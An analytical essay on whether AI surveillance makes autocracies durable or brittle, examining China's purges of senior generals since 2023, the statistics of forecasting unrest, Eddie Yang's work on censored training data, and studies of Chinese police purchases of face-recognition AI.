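Hindsight makes almost any failed decision look foolish. Egorov and Sonin concede that every disaster on their list had arguments in its favor beforehand. Argentina's military rulers had reasons to expect a muted British response when they invaded the Falkland Islands in 1982. Before Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, most analysts who assumed that Putin would act rationally thought he was bluffing. Researchers could reduce hindsight bias by asking experts to rate a mix of failed and successful decisions, using only documents from before the outcome with names and dates removed. If the experts rated the failures no worse than the successes, most of the supposed errors were probably bad luck.

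A list of famous blunders also can't give an error rate, because it leaves out the wars that dictators considered and decided against. Four disasters in 400 major decisions is a lower rate than two in 50. The count should include democracies too. Egorov and Sonin note that the United States dramatically underestimated the costs of the civil war and reconstruction that would follow its 2003 invasion of Iraq. To measure the rate, researchers would have to choose a type of decision in advance, such as building large dams or changing national subsidies, and score every case.

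Concealment is harder to deal with, because censorship can hide failed policies just as it hides protests. The best protection is to count errors that leave physical traces, such as empty housing estates, or cause deaths that later show up in a census. But even a census can fail. The Soviet state executed the officials who ran the 1937 census after it produced unwelcome results, according to the Becker Friedman Institute.

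Choosing a comparison group is also difficult. China differs from any democracy in far more than its use of AI, so it would be better to compare Chinese cities that adopted language models early with those that adopted them later. But the early adopters included Beijing, Shenzhen and Guangzhou, which are rich and probably well run anyway, and the push for shared models will leave fewer places without them. Comparing areas of policy within one city may work better. If AI makes autocracies durable, errors should become rarer first where sensors and payment records replace officials' reports. If it makes them brittle, small errors will disappear there too, but very large ones will come from decisions that rest on officials' word or the leader's own beliefs.

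## What do purges of officials and generals reveal?

A dictator's colleagues are usually more dangerous to him than his subjects are. Svolik's *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* reports that about two-thirds of the dictators who served between 1946 and 2008 lost power by unconstitutional means, and that regime insiders overthrew more than two-thirds of those. Insiders therefore overthrew a little under half of all the dictators of the period.

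Svolik describes two problems that every dictator faces: controlling the population and sharing power with the people who help him govern. Street cameras and censorship mostly help with the first. Purges, in which a leader removes members of the ruling elite for whatever stated reason, provide some evidence of how he handles the second. They are more directly relevant to the leader's survival than to the regime's, since a regime can outlast a coup that removes him.

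### What better surveillance of insiders should change

If AI lets a ruler read his generals' messages and trace their money, he can catch a plotter early and leave everyone else alone. The durable view therefore predicts narrow, infrequent purges and few coup attempts. On the brittle view, he still can't tell loyal generals from frightened ones, so he will purge widely and repeatedly, remove people he chose himself, and replace them with less able officers chosen mainly for loyalty.

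Timing complicates the comparison, because better surveillance would at first uncover old offences. Suppose 30 of a country's top generals take bribes and their replacements are honest. Inspectors who catch a tenth of the remaining offenders each year will remove three in the first year. A new system that catches half each year will remove 15 in the first year, seven or eight in the second and about four in the third. A burst of purges that soon fades could therefore mean that surveillance works. Purges that go on for years, and reach generals promoted after the system arrived, fit the brittle view better.

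### Strength or fear

Purging powerful people is risky because a general who expects to lose his post, and perhaps his life, may attempt a coup while he still commands troops. A ruler who fears his generals has reason to wait until they are too weak or divided to strike back. A purge may therefore be a sign that the ruler is already fairly safe, since the rulers in most danger may purge nobody.

Which people a ruler purges can be as informative as how many. The political scientists Edward Goldring and Austin Matthews studied individual elites in 16 autocracies between 1922 and 2020 and found that dictators were more likely to purge a regime's first generation of leaders, who had power and connections of their own. A ruler has most reason to fear these people, but also needs strength to remove them.

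A purge suggests that the ruler distrusted someone and thought he could safely remove that person. The distrust fits the view that AI makes autocracies brittle, and the confidence fits the view that it makes them durable, so we can't tell which view is right from the number of purges alone.

### Loyal successors and well-informed insiders

In Egorov and Sonin's model, a frightened ruler prefers a less able adviser, which is a reason to expect purged officials to have weaker successors. Their survey of research, *Authoritarian Institutions* (2024), says that dictators end up, almost as a rule, surrounded by loyal but incompetent subordinates. It also says that the ministries, intelligence services and military units that should keep a ruler informed fail to do so, often because of how he has organised them.

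If competence makes a subordinate threatening, the most competent subordinates should be the most likely to be purged. A researcher could test this by comparing the people removed with colleagues of the same rank who kept their jobs, and by comparing successors' experience with their predecessors'. A drop in experience would also matter for policy, because weak advisers make large mistakes more likely.

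A different model seems at first to support the brittle view. In *Selectorate's information and dictator's accountability*, Gilli and Li (2021) show that a dictator can make worse choices when his key backers know more about him. In the model, a good ruler wants policies that benefit the public, while a bad one gains privately from harmful policies. Backers who can't tell which kind they have judge him by his policies, so a bad ruler may choose good ones to avoid a coup. Once they know he is bad, good policies can no longer change their minds, so he has no reason to choose them.

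His backers may still keep him, because after a coup the new ruler picks his own circle at random from the population. If that circle is 5% of the population, each old backer has only a 5% chance of being in it.

The model therefore gives no reason to think that a ruler who watches his generals more closely will govern worse. It would apply to AI if AI helped the generals understand him. Gilli and Li use it mainly to explain why rulers such as the last Shah of Iran and Robert Mugabe of Zimbabwe governed worse the longer they stayed. Xi Jinping has led China's Communist Party since 2012, so his conduct might have deteriorated by now even without AI. A fair comparison would be with other rulers in their fourteenth year.

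### China's generals since 2023

Xi has purged his generals in two waves. According to *Why Is Xi Still Purging His Generals?* (Wuthnow 2026), an official report named 31 current or former generals punished between 2012 and early 2015. The most prominent first-wave victims owed their posts to Xi's rival and predecessor Jiang Zemin. The second wave began in July 2023 in the Rocket Force, which controls China's nuclear missiles. Xi himself had appointed everyone purged in that wave over the next two and a half years.

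The size of the second wave depends on how researchers treat officers who vanish. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), an American think tank, keeps a database of purges among the top two ranks, updated to 20 February (CSIS 2026). Lin, Hart and colleagues (2026) use it in *The Purges Within China's Military Are Even Deeper Than You Think* to count 36 officers whom the state has officially purged since 2022 and another 65 who were missing from events they should have attended or may otherwise have been purged. An absence does not prove that an officer has been purged. Wang Qiang, who headed one of China's five regional "theatre" commands, went missing and then reappeared, although he later lost the post.

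Even with that caution, the figures for full generals are extreme. Of the 47 officers who held that rank in 2022 or reached it later, 41 are confirmed or suspected victims of the purges. Xi promoted 35 officers to the rank from 2020 onward, and 32 of them appear to have come under investigation. Of those 32, 29 are confirmed or suspected victims, and three seem to have come through the investigation. Of the other three officers, one died and two were promoted only in December 2025.

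The Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces, had six generals besides Xi after the party congress of 2022. Only one is left.

| General | Role | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Li Shangfu | Defence minister | Removed in 2023, expelled from the party in 2024 |
| Miao Hua | Head of political work, including appointments | Expelled in October 2025 |
| He Weidong | Vice-chairman | Last seen in March 2025, expelled that October |
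| Zhang Youxia | Senior vice-chairman | Under investigation from January 2026, expulsion confirmed that October |
| Liu Zhenli | Chief of the Joint Staff Department | Under investigation from January 2026, expulsion confirmed that October |
| Zhang Shengmin | Head of discipline inspection | Promoted to vice-chairman in October 2025 |

Removals continued through 2026. The legislature expelled six more generals in June (Zhang, *China removes 6 generals from legislature amid ongoing anti-corruption drive*, 2026). In August, Zhang Youxia and Liu lost their seats on the state's version of the commission, seven months after the investigation became public (AsiaOne, *China removes 2 top generals from supreme military command body*, 2026). In late October, a meeting of the party's Central Committee confirmed 33 expulsions (Caixin, *五中全会人事调整一览 张升民上将增选为中央政治局委员*, 2026). Those expelled included civilians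 such as Ma Xingrui, a former party chief of Xinjiang, so the figure should not be added to the count of officers.

Xi has been slow to fill the gaps. The theatre command responsible for Taiwan had no commander from March to December 2025, Bonny Lin notes in CSIS's *Assessing Xi’s Unprecedented Purges of China’s Military*. In February 2026, only 11 of 52 key posts had a confirmed holder. Acting officers filled 23, 12 seemed vacant, and Lin and colleagues had no information on the other six.

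Two officers became full generals in July, according to Associated Press' *China's military promotes 2 new generals after anti-corruption purge thins ranks* (2026). A month later, new generals had taken over key commands, but many other senior posts still had acting or unconfirmed holders, according to observers quoted in CNA's *What China's new PLA leaders reveal about Xi's unfinished military rebuild* (2026). The Central Military Commission still had only two of its seven members at the end of October, ABC News' *China elevates a military general to Politburo, seeks to strengthen party discipline* (2026) reported, about three years after Li Shangfu's removal. In November, outsiders were still working out who held which post, and identified new theatre commanders from insignia and seating arrangements at a meeting in Beijing, as described in The Star's *China's new PLA theatre chiefs identified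 as anti-corruption drive clears ranks* (2026).

Long vacancies are partly due to a shortage of eligible officers, so they don't by themselves show that a ruler trusts nobody. In the CSIS collection, Taylor Fravel of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology points out that only officers one grade down can fill the top posts. The purges have removed 56 officers from the 145 posts at that grade, and an officer usually spends three to five years in a grade before promotion.

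### Have the successors been less competent?

Of the purged officers still on active duty, 61% had made their careers in operations rather than political work. This could mean that Xi targeted people with the skill to organise a coup, but it could also reflect the mix of posts. Each theatre command and each branch of the armed forces has both a commander and a political commissar, so if Xi showed no preference, about half of those purged at that level should be commanders. Fravel's figure is 53%. One grade down, operational officers make up 68% of those purged, but that grade also includes chiefs of staff and often several deputy commanders, so operational officers may have held more of the posts.

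There is some evidence that the armed forces became less competent. In 2024 they took three or four days to launch a large exercise in response to events in Taiwan. In April 2025, soon after the theatre commander's detention, they took 19 days, and Lin describes the result as hastily organised. A much better-planned exercise took place in December, a week after a new commander took over. Lin accepts that politics could explain the delays. Routine activity around Taiwan mostly held steady or increased, and the number of exercises on the Indian border barely changed.

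Routine work went smoothly while complex tasks ran into trouble, which is roughly what we would expect if AI makes autocracies brittle. But the trouble probably came from missing commanders, and a purge would have left posts empty even without AI.

The successors may also be good at their jobs. Wuthnow, writing in the same collection, expects them to be better educated and more technically literate than the people they replace. The two theatre commanders promoted in December 2025 have no combat experience, but hardly any Chinese officer does, because the country last fought a full-scale war in 1979. Combat experience is therefore a poor measure of their competence, and their performance in unscripted exercises would be a fairer one.

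### What the analysts infer

Wuthnow tests four explanations of the purges against the careers of 43 officers whom the Pentagon listed as having fallen by the end of 2025. A clean-up of one corrupt department doesn't explain enough of the cases, because 13 of the 15 victims up to June 2024 came from the Rocket Force or weapons procurement, but 21 of the next 25 came from elsewhere. A feud between factions explains only some cases, since just 18 of the 43 had worked with or near He Weidong. The idea that Xi, like Stalin, purges continually to keep subordinates afraid fits the fall of Zhang Youxia, who was close to Xi and knew how to command troops. Wuthnow thinks the best overall explanation is that Xi wanted the armed forces ready for war by 2027 and found that they weren't.

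Thomas Christensen, a professor at Columbia University, calls the corruption charge against Zhang Youxia "a red herring" because the whole army has long been corrupt. If he is right, purges are a weaker test of surveillance. Where almost everyone has taken or tolerated bribes, a perfect detection system would flag almost everyone, and the leader would still have to decide whom to remove. His choice would reveal his fears or priorities but little about how well his surveillance works.

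Xi's earlier appointment of the victims seems more informative, whatever his motive for removing them. If he removed them for corruption, incompetence or disloyalty, he had apparently misjudged them when he promoted them. This counts against the idea that he knows his own elite well. But he may have known that they were corrupt and promoted them anyway, since a compromised general is easy to dismiss. Or he may be removing people regularly on principle, as Stalin did, so that nobody feels secure.

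China's record appears to contradict the prediction that purges will be early, narrow and infrequent. But it is evidence against the view that AI makes autocracies durable only if AI was used to monitor the generals, and there is some reason to doubt that. Wuthnow traces the cases to the military's own discipline inspectors and notes that civilian auditors and the Ministry of State Security have not been able to investigate the army. China could therefore have excellent surveillance of its citizens but poor surveillance of its officers.

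China also purged its high command on a similar scale before it had any such technology. John Culver of the Brookings Institution recalls in the CSIS collection that, after the Tiananmen Square massacre of 1989, party leaders replaced six of seven regional commanders within three years and cut the Central Military Commission from ten members to four. Xi's purge goes deeper, but the earlier one shows that an autocracy can purge its high command without AI and remain in power for decades.

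A purge can leave a country less able to fight a war but its rulers better able to survive an uprising. Culver thinks Xi's present purge may make the regime safer at home, because the replacements would be more likely to obey orders to use troops against protesters. In 1989, senior officers resisted doing so for weeks.

### Facts that would separate the two views

Repeat removals from the same post would show whether vetting improves. All four past commanders of the Rocket Force have fallen, including Wang Houbin, a naval officer appointed after the first removals, so choosing an outsider evidently did not solve the problem. But with 87% of all generals purged or missing, there would be about a 57% chance (0.87⁴ ≈ 0.57) of losing four in a row even if the Rocket Force were no worse than anywhere else. The state has officially confirmed all four cases, which is rarer than a general being purged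 or missing, so the sequence still suggests some trouble particular to the Rocket Force.

The generals promoted since December 2025 offer a cleaner test. In Xinhua's *Communique of the Fifth Plenary Session of the 20th Central Committee* (2026), party leaders claimed to have removed serious hidden dangers from the military. If so, the new generals should stay in office much longer than the earlier generals promoted from 2020 onward. Researchers should measure the share of serving generals purged each year rather than the number, which will probably drop anyway because so few of the earlier generals are left.

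The delay between an offence and its detection is a more direct measure of what the ruler can see. The investigation of Rocket Force procurement reaches back to the branch's formation in 2015, eight years before the first removals. If AI improves surveillance of the elite, this delay should be shorter for more recent offences. Researchers would have to follow offences from each year for the same length of time, because an offence from 2025 can appear in a list compiled in 2026 only if someone caught it quickly. They would also need the dates of the offences, which the authorities seldom publish, and some evidence that officials acted soon after learning of an offence rather than waiting years for a convenient moment.

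The best evidence of whether AI played a part would be how each case began. Wuthnow suggests that inspectors started with lower-level aides and worked their way up to Zhang Youxia, which is how investigators worked long before AI. Automated monitoring would probably instead bring down officers with no career links at about the same time, for similar payments or messages. Some of the people purged since 2024 do seem unconnected, but inspectors told to look more widely would also have found unconnected people. The state has good reason to hide any system that reads its generals' messages, so its silence is only weak evidence that no such system exists.

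## How accurate are the state's own predictions of unrest?

Rulers watch both their generals and their citizens to learn of trouble before it starts. A state that uses AI for this produces warnings about particular people, places and dates, which could later be checked against events. An archive of these warnings would be better evidence of what a ruler could see than protest counts, surveys or purges, although it is easy to score the warnings incorrectly.

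### Why 99.9% accuracy can be worthless

Suppose a country has one uprising in 1,000 days. A program that predicts "no uprising tomorrow" every evening would be 99.9% accurate but useless, because it would miss the one uprising.

Precision and recall reveal the problem. Precision is the share of warnings that turn out to be right. Recall, also called sensitivity, is the share of real events that the system warned about. The program above has a recall of zero, and its precision is undefined because it never issues a warning.

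Accuracy can also overstate how well a more realistic system performs. *Planned Event Forecasting using Future Mentions and Related Entity Extraction* (2025) describes software that searches news articles for protests people have announced. The step that links the people, groups and places in an article had an accuracy of 87%, a precision of 64.3% and a recall of 63%. Given those figures, only about 18% of the possible links were relevant, so a program that rejected every link would have been about 82% accurate.

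A skill score builds this comparison into the measure:

skill = 1 − (error of the system ÷ error of a forecast that uses only the base rate)

A skill score of 1 means the forecasts were perfect, 0 means they were no better than always forecasting the base rate (how often the event happens), and a negative score means they were worse than that. For forecasts stated as probabilities, the usual measure of error is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't.

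A forecaster who gives the uprising a 0.1% chance every day has a total error of about 1.0 over the 1,000 days. A system that gives a 10% chance to each of ten days, including the day of the uprising, and 0% to the rest has a total error of 0.9, so its skill is about 10%. If it gives each of those ten days a 30% chance instead, its total error rises to 1.3 and its skill falls to −30%. A security service that exaggerates its warnings can therefore do worse than one that forecasts the average rate every day.

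The baseline should include anything that can be predicted from the calendar. *From Seasonality to Semantics* (2026), on forecasting roadblocks in Bolivia, examines how much press reports add to a model that uses only the trend and the time of year. A Chinese system that predicted wage protests before the Lunar New Year would need to outperform the same kind of model.

### The calibration dilemma

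Most systems for finding dangerous people give everyone a score and flag those above a cut-off. Anastasopoulos and Lian call the resulting trade-off between false alarms and missed threats "the autocrat's calibration dilemma".

In one of their examples, one person in 10,000 is a genuine threat, or 100 people in a population of one million. If the system flags 99% of the threats and correctly leaves 99% of everyone else unflagged (a specificity of 99%), it will flag 99 of the 100 threats. It will also flag 1% of the other 999,900 people, which is 9,999 false alarms, so about one flag in a hundred will be correct.

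The first three rows of the table show what happens when officials raise the cut-off of that system. In these rows, the scores of threats and of harmless people are assumed to follow two bell curves of equal width. The last row shows a better system.

| System | Threats flagged, out of 100 | Harmless people flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, low cut-off | 99 | 9,999 | 1% |
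| Original, higher cut-off | 94 | 1,000 | 9% |
| Original, very high cut-off | 82 | 100 | 45% |
| Better system, 99.99% specificity | 99 | 100 | 50% |

On these assumptions the dilemma is fairly mild, since officials can eliminate 99% of the false alarms if they accept missing 17 more threats. The tradeoff is probably worse with real scores, because bell curves are a poor guide to the most extreme person in 10,000, and the highest scores may belong to people who are odd but not dangerous.

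### Would better AI help?

Engineers can't control how rare dissent is, but they can try to reduce the error rate of the state's predictions. Anastasopoulos and Lian write that "no amount of processing power can change this arithmetic of rare events," but the arithmetic depends on both numbers.

*The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026), which is about predicting violent crime, works out how good a system has to be. For a flag to be right at least half the time,

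chance of flagging a real threat ÷ chance of flagging a harmless person ≥ (1 − base rate) ÷ base rate

The condition applies to every kind of model and to human judgement. With one threat in 10,000 people, the ratio must reach 9,999. The original system reaches 99 and the better one reaches 9,900, so about half the better system's flags are right. Anastasopoulos and Lian are therefore right that the requirement is severe, but wrong that no improvement could meet it. It is unclear whether any real system could, because it would have to wrongly flag no more than one in 10,000 harmless people on a question as vague as who might become dangerous.

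The state can also check its flags before acting on them. If it ran a second test with the same error rates on the 10,098 people the original system flagged, that test would flag 98 threats and about 100 harmless people, nearly matching the better system. This works only if the two tests make different mistakes. A second model adds very little if it uses the same messages and wrongly flags the same joke.

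Checking by hand is slow, and Anastasopoulos and Lian expect alerts to pile up. For a population of 1.4 billion, the original system would produce about 14 million flags each time it scanned everyone. At two hours per flag, checking them would take roughly 16,000 people a year. Law (2026), in *China's AI-Empowered Censorship*, cites a Taiwanese institute's estimate that China spent 1.33 trillion yuan, or about $200 billion, on "stability maintenance" in 2019, so it could afford the staff for an annual scan. Daily scans would require far more staff, unless a language model did most of the checking. False alarms do political damage mainly when police punish people because of them, and as Pan argues, Chinese officials already tolerate many.

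A state may not need to identify individuals to predict unrest. Freedom House counted 5,343 acts of dissent in China in 2025. Spread over roughly 2,800 counties and districts and 52 weeks, that gives a base rate of up to about 3.7% for a given place and week. At that rate, a warning would be right half the time if it were only about 26 times as likely in weeks with dissent as in weeks without. Nationwide uprisings are so rare that a model has almost no examples to learn from, so AI could become very good at forecasting wage disputes without getting much better at forecasting revolutions.

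### Adaptation and doctored records

Anastasopoulos and Lian give two stronger reasons to doubt that better models would solve the problem. The first is that once police rely on certain keywords, journeys or contacts, people with something to hide avoid them, so the model describes how dissidents used to behave. Anastasopoulos and Lian connect this with Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target.

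Organisers can lower a system's recall by changing their behaviour, and better software can't always make up for it. If half of them leave their phones at home and plan face to face, a system that works from phone data will miss most of that half. But a phone left at home on the day of a march is also data, and a state that retrains its models daily may learn to use it. The outcome depends on which side adapts faster, which can't be worked out from how rare unrest is.

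The second reply is that reports can be false. Officials may invent threats as well as hide unrest, and companies may overstate the reliability of the surveillance systems they sell.

Hidden unrest can make a prediction system look more accurate than it is. In an invented example, a province has 100 protests, of which officials report 60 and hide 40. The model predicted 54 of the reported protests and ten of the hidden ones. Its recall, the share of protests it predicted, is 90% when measured against the official reports but 64% when measured against all the protests. The ten correct predictions of hidden protests are recorded as false alarms, so engineers trying to reduce false alarms retrain the model not to make such predictions.

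### Eddie Yang's experiment

Yang, now at Purdue University, tested whether repression degrades the data a repressive state needs. In Farrell's account, Yang scored the political sensitivity of ten million posts from the Chinese social media platform Weibo with a model that a Chinese social media company used. He then compared the model's accuracy at different levels of existing censorship and repression.

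The predictions were less accurate where there had been more repression. According to the abstract reprinted on Marginal Revolution, the drop in accuracy was larger during crises, "when people reveal their true preferences". Adding uncensored Twitter posts to the training data improved accuracy, but adding more censored data barely did. In a later version of the paper, *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control*, Yang reports the same pattern and calls its cause the "authoritarian data problem".

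A filter learns to recognise dangerous posts from examples. If people are too frightened to call for a leader's resignation, the training data contains no such calls, and collecting ten times as much data from the same people would not add any. In a crisis, people start posting these calls, which the filter has not been trained to recognise.

The idea came from earlier work on encyclopedias. Yang and Roberts (2021), in *Censorship of Online Encyclopedias*, trained language software separately on Baidu Baike, a censored Chinese online encyclopedia, and on Chinese-language Wikipedia, which China regularly blocks. The software trained on Baidu Baike associated very different adjectives with topics such as democracy and collective action than the software trained on Wikipedia did. Baidu Baike is also much bigger. Yang (2024), in *Authoritarianism Could Poison AI*, reports that it has over 27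 million entries, compared with 1.3 million for Chinese Wikipedia.

Farrell's account and the abstracts of Yang's paper give the direction of these effects but not their size, so it is hard to say how much they would harm a regime. A fall in accuracy from 95% to 93% would be a nuisance, but a fall to 60% could make censorship fail when the regime most needs it.

Raw accuracy can also fall in a crisis even if the filter is no worse than before. Suppose a filter catches 80% of sensitive posts and correctly passes 99% of harmless ones. If 1% of posts are sensitive, its accuracy is 98.8%. If a crisis raises that share to 30%, its accuracy falls to 93.3%, although both rates are unchanged. Its precision, the share of flagged posts that are actually sensitive, rises from 45% to 97%. To show that a crisis makes the filter worse at detecting sensitive posts, a researcher would need to find that it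 catches a smaller share of them.

The experiment is still the most direct evidence for the brittle view's claim about information, because it used a working commercial model. But a censor needs to recognise a dangerous sentence when it appears, whereas forecasting unrest requires knowing about anger that nobody has yet put into words. Self-censorship probably harms forecasts more than it harms censorship, though Yang didn't test that.

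The Twitter result partly supports the view that AI makes autocracies durable, since a government can collect foreign posts too. *The Authoritarian Data Problem* (Yang and Roberts, 2023) makes this point about data from democracies in general. Law, a Hong Kong activist and former legislator, thinks foreign data is a limited remedy because people inside China use coded slang that rarely appears on Western platforms. He says that in academic simulations, imported data didn't make up for the bias. He also advises Chinese people abroad to write plainly, so that censors can't learn the code from their posts.

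### Do newer language models change the result?

Traditional filters are crude. Platforms generally use keyword lists, according to ChinaFile's *Service-Level Censorship*, and the software deletes any post containing a listed word or sends it to a human reviewer. Trained classifiers do better. *A Classification System Approach in Predicting Chinese Censorship* (2025) found that BERT, a language model from 2018 that researchers trained further for the task, was better than simpler statistical methods at predicting which Weibo posts censors would remove.

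A large language model may not need thousands of labelled examples to find dissent, because it has already been trained on an enormous amount of text, some of it uncensored, and can follow a written instruction to look for it. TechCrunch reported on a leaked Chinese dataset, with entries as recent as December 2024, that seems to have been made for this purpose. Xiao Qiang, who studies Chinese censorship at the University of California, Berkeley, told the site he expects such a model to make information control much more efficient and fine-grained. The leak doesn't show how often the model was right.

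There are also reasons to think the data problem will persist. In Truex's interview, Roberts extends Yang's argument to language models with built-in censorship. She has found that DeepSeek refuses to analyse some Chinese legal documents and gets others wrong, and a police force that relied on such a model might meet the same refusals in a crisis. Pan once had a DeepSeek conversation about Great Wall tickets deleted because it had turned to Mao Zedong. She attributes such deletions to the application around the model, so the police could presumably avoid them by running the model themselves.

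State propaganda can also change what a model learns. UC San Diego's *Governments may shape what AI chatbots say* describes a study in which adding small amounts of Chinese state media to the training data systematically changed a model's answers to political questions. Waight and Yang say in *State media control impacts the output of US-based LLMs* that the findings held when they repeated parts of the research just before publication. But a model that praises the party may still be able to recognise criticism of it, as a loyal censor can.

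Censors might also benefit from a system that judges posts badly. Cao, Li and Yue (2025), in *AI-tocracy*, tested an automated censorship system that a leading Chinese internet company sells. They found that its decisions differed notably from those of human-led censorship, but concluded that its main strength was profiling users and sorting information on a large scale. Police could use such a system to decide whom to visit even if it missed a new slogan.

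Newer models have probably reduced the part of the problem caused by unfamiliar language. They can't read what people never write, though Amodei would reply that they may infer it from other traces. A good test would repeat Yang's experiment with a current model, using posts from before and during a crisis. The crisis would have to come after the model's training ended, because otherwise the training data might cover it. *Revealing Hidden Mechanisms of Cross-Country Content Moderation with Natural Language Processing* (2025) offers part of a template. It tests specially trained classifiers and large language models without that special training on predicting which posts were censored in five countries, including Russia and Turkey.

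Human reviewers are another weak point in a crisis. Chinese companies posted more than 1.7 million job advertisements involving censorship between 2015 and 2022, according to Open Technology Fund's *A Silent Silencing Industry* (2025). People still make the final decision in ambiguous cases, according to Law. Suppose the software normally passes 1% of posts to reviewers. If a crisis doubles the number of posts and new slogans raise the ambiguous share to 5%, the reviewers have ten times as much to read. A language model that could settle most of those cases would remove the bottleneck.

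### What each view predicts about skill

The state's forecasts of unrest should keep their skill in a crisis if the durable view is right, and lose it if the brittle view is right. To test this fairly, a researcher would take forecasts the state recorded in advance, split them between calm periods and shocks, and score each group against its own base rate.

*A Mixed-Methods Analysis of Repression and Mobilization in Bangladesh's July Revolution* (2025) found that machine learning could predict the next day's protests well during the 2024 uprising, and that recent visible brutality by the state was the best predictor. But in the middle of an uprising, predicting that tomorrow will be like today also works well, so forecasts made after a crisis has begun should be compared with that baseline. Rulers most need to know when unrest will start, so researchers should score predictions of its start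 separately from predictions of its continuation.

National crises are rare, but local ones are common enough to make this test much quicker than waiting for regimes to fall. Suppose a system normally warns of 80% of protests, but researchers check one protest from each of ten unrelated local crises, such as a factory closure or a death in custody, and find that it warned of only four. If the system were still as accurate as usual, the chance of a result this poor would be below 1%. Ten protests in the same crisis would be much weaker evidence, because one mistake could explain all the misses. Researchers would also need to know how well police forecast such protests before they had AI, because every forecaster does worse in a crisis and human informants may have done worse still.

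If police act on a correct forecast and prevent the protest, the forecast looks like a false alarm in the record. The best cases for measuring accuracy are therefore warnings that nobody acted on, including those just below the cut-off for sending police.

### What outsiders can observe

Governments don't publish these forecasts, but parts of them leak. Law describes leaked files on surveillance systems that China exports, in which AI flags "suspicious" users or internet traffic and human analysts review the alerts and adjust the system's sensitivity. A dated log of those adjustments could show whether analysts kept loosening the settings and then tightening them after a surprise, a pattern Anastasopoulos and Lian call "threshold whiplash." The flags alone would not be enough to calculate precision, because we would also need to know what the flagged people did.

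Leaks also give a skewed sample. Tech Policy Press' *Researchers detail how AI systems can enable authoritarianism* covers a study of six state AI systems, chosen partly because journalists, public sources and leaks provided enough reliable information about them. Systems that cause scandals are more likely to be this well documented than systems that work quietly.

China's public filings and police tenders are a more regular source of evidence. Since March 2022, platforms whose recommendation algorithms could influence public opinion or mobilise people have had to file details with the internet regulator and update them when the systems change. Tenders show what police want to buy and when, and *MIT study reveals how AI helps China's authoritarian regime stay in control* reports that police buy more face-recognition AI after unrest. A tender may also state the error rate the buyer will accept.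 These documents can show when forecasting changed, but not whether it became more accurate, because none of them records how well a system performs once police are using it.

Police movements are the closest thing to a public record of what the state expected. For each known protest, a researcher could note whether officers were waiting before the first protesters arrived. The share of protests where they were is a rough estimate of recall. This estimate will be too low if police sometimes know about a protest and let it go ahead, or if researchers can't find and count the protests that police stop from forming. Researchers should leave out routine deployments, such as those on the anniversary of the Tiananmen Square massacre, because they require no forecast.

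When police deploy and no protest follows, the prediction is harder to judge, because it may have been a false alarm or the deployment may have deterred the protest. Local evidence can sometimes show which. The warning was probably right if residents had been sharing a time and place to meet or police turned people back at the station, and probably wrong if nobody in the area can say why the officers came. Censors delete some of the invitations, so researchers would have to save posts as they appear.

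Travel restrictions leave a similar trace. Anastasopoulos and Lian recount that in 2022, local officials in Henan reportedly turned bank depositors' health codes red to stop them travelling to protest over their frozen savings. The officials had identified a group likely to protest, but anyone with a list of the bank's angry customers could have done the same. To credit AI with such a forecast, a researcher would have to show that it identified people who were not on the list.

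## Which natural experiments can isolate the effect of AI?

Police and threatened rulers tend to buy AI surveillance where they expect trouble, so comparing places that have it with places that don't is misleading. Suppose one city would have 40 protests a year without AI and another would have 10. If only the first city buys AI, and this halves its protests, it will still have 20, twice as many as the second. Comparing the two cities would make it look as if AI causes protests.

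Natural experiments avoid this mistake by using differences that the police did not choose. The best ones so far rely on the weather or on the order in which the Chinese state installed its cameras. They measure local protests, arrests or obedience rather than the survival of a regime, so they are only indirect evidence on whether AI makes autocracies durable or brittle.

### Police contracts and the weather

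In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) followed 344 Chinese prefectures, the level of government between the province and the county, quarter by quarter. To measure AI, they searched almost three million government contracts from 2013 to 2019 for those won by 7,837 makers of face-recognition software. Police and other security agencies had signed 28,023 of the contracts these firms won. To measure unrest, they used 9,267 protests, demands and threats from 2014 to 2020 recorded in GDELT, a machine-coded news database.

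"AI-tocracy" found that police buy more AI after unrest. When a prefecture had one standard deviation more unrest in a quarter, its police bought 0.20 standard deviations more AI in the next. Purchases had risen only slightly beforehand, so the police seem to have been reacting to unrest rather than expecting it. They also bought more high-resolution cameras after unrest. A year after buying AI, police forces were hiring fewer people, and a larger share of new hires worked at desks. This gives some support to those who think AI makes autocracies durable, since they expect machines to replace human watchers.

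Something else could have caused both the unrest and the purchases. An economic boom, for example, might bring labour disputes and fill the local treasury. Beraja and colleagues therefore used the weather as an instrument, something that changes the amount of unrest but should affect AI purchases only through that unrest. On a day when people are protesting in several parts of China, a thunderstorm may determine whether they also protest in a particular prefecture. The researchers used software to pick the most useful predictors of local unrest from 18 weather measurements, their combinations, and whether there was unrest elsewhere in the country that day.

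With the weather instrument, one standard deviation more unrest led to 0.35 to 0.38 standard deviations more AI. The exact figure depends on a random step in the method. Across 100 different random settings, the median was 0.24, close to the estimate made without the instrument.

It is harder to tell whether the AI reduces unrest, because police bought it in response to unrest, which biases a simple comparison of prefectures with more and less AI. Beraja and colleagues therefore looked at weather that usually brings unrest and tested whether it brings less where the police already own more AI. The table gives their estimates, in standard deviations of unrest.

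| What the prefecture already had | Effect of unrest-prone weather at an average level | Change in that effect for each standard deviation more |
|---|---|---|
| Police AI | 0.92 to 0.95 | −0.23 to −0.27 |
| Police AI combined with cameras | 0.91 to 0.94 | −0.57 to −0.66 |
| AI bought by other public bodies | 0.94 to 0.98 | −0.04 to −0.05, not clearly different from zero |
| Unrest in the previous quarter | 0.98 | −0.01, not clearly different from zero |

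A one-standard-deviation increase in police AI weakened the effect of the weather by about a quarter. The paper reports that AI combined with cameras cut the effect in half, but its published coefficients imply a cut of 62% to 70%. Cameras alone had no detectable effect.

AI bought by public bodies such as banks, hospitals and schools serves as a placebo. If well-run prefectures both bought new technology and had calmer citizens, this AI should also have appeared to reduce unrest, but it did not. Accounting for police hiring left the result almost unchanged.

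The study also suggests that unrest improves the tools. Firms that won their first police contract in a prefecture with recent unrest had produced about 49% more software two years later. In MIT News' *How an “AI-tocracy” emerges*, Beraja says the results suggest the technology is effective in "chilling unrest".

### Weak points in the weather study

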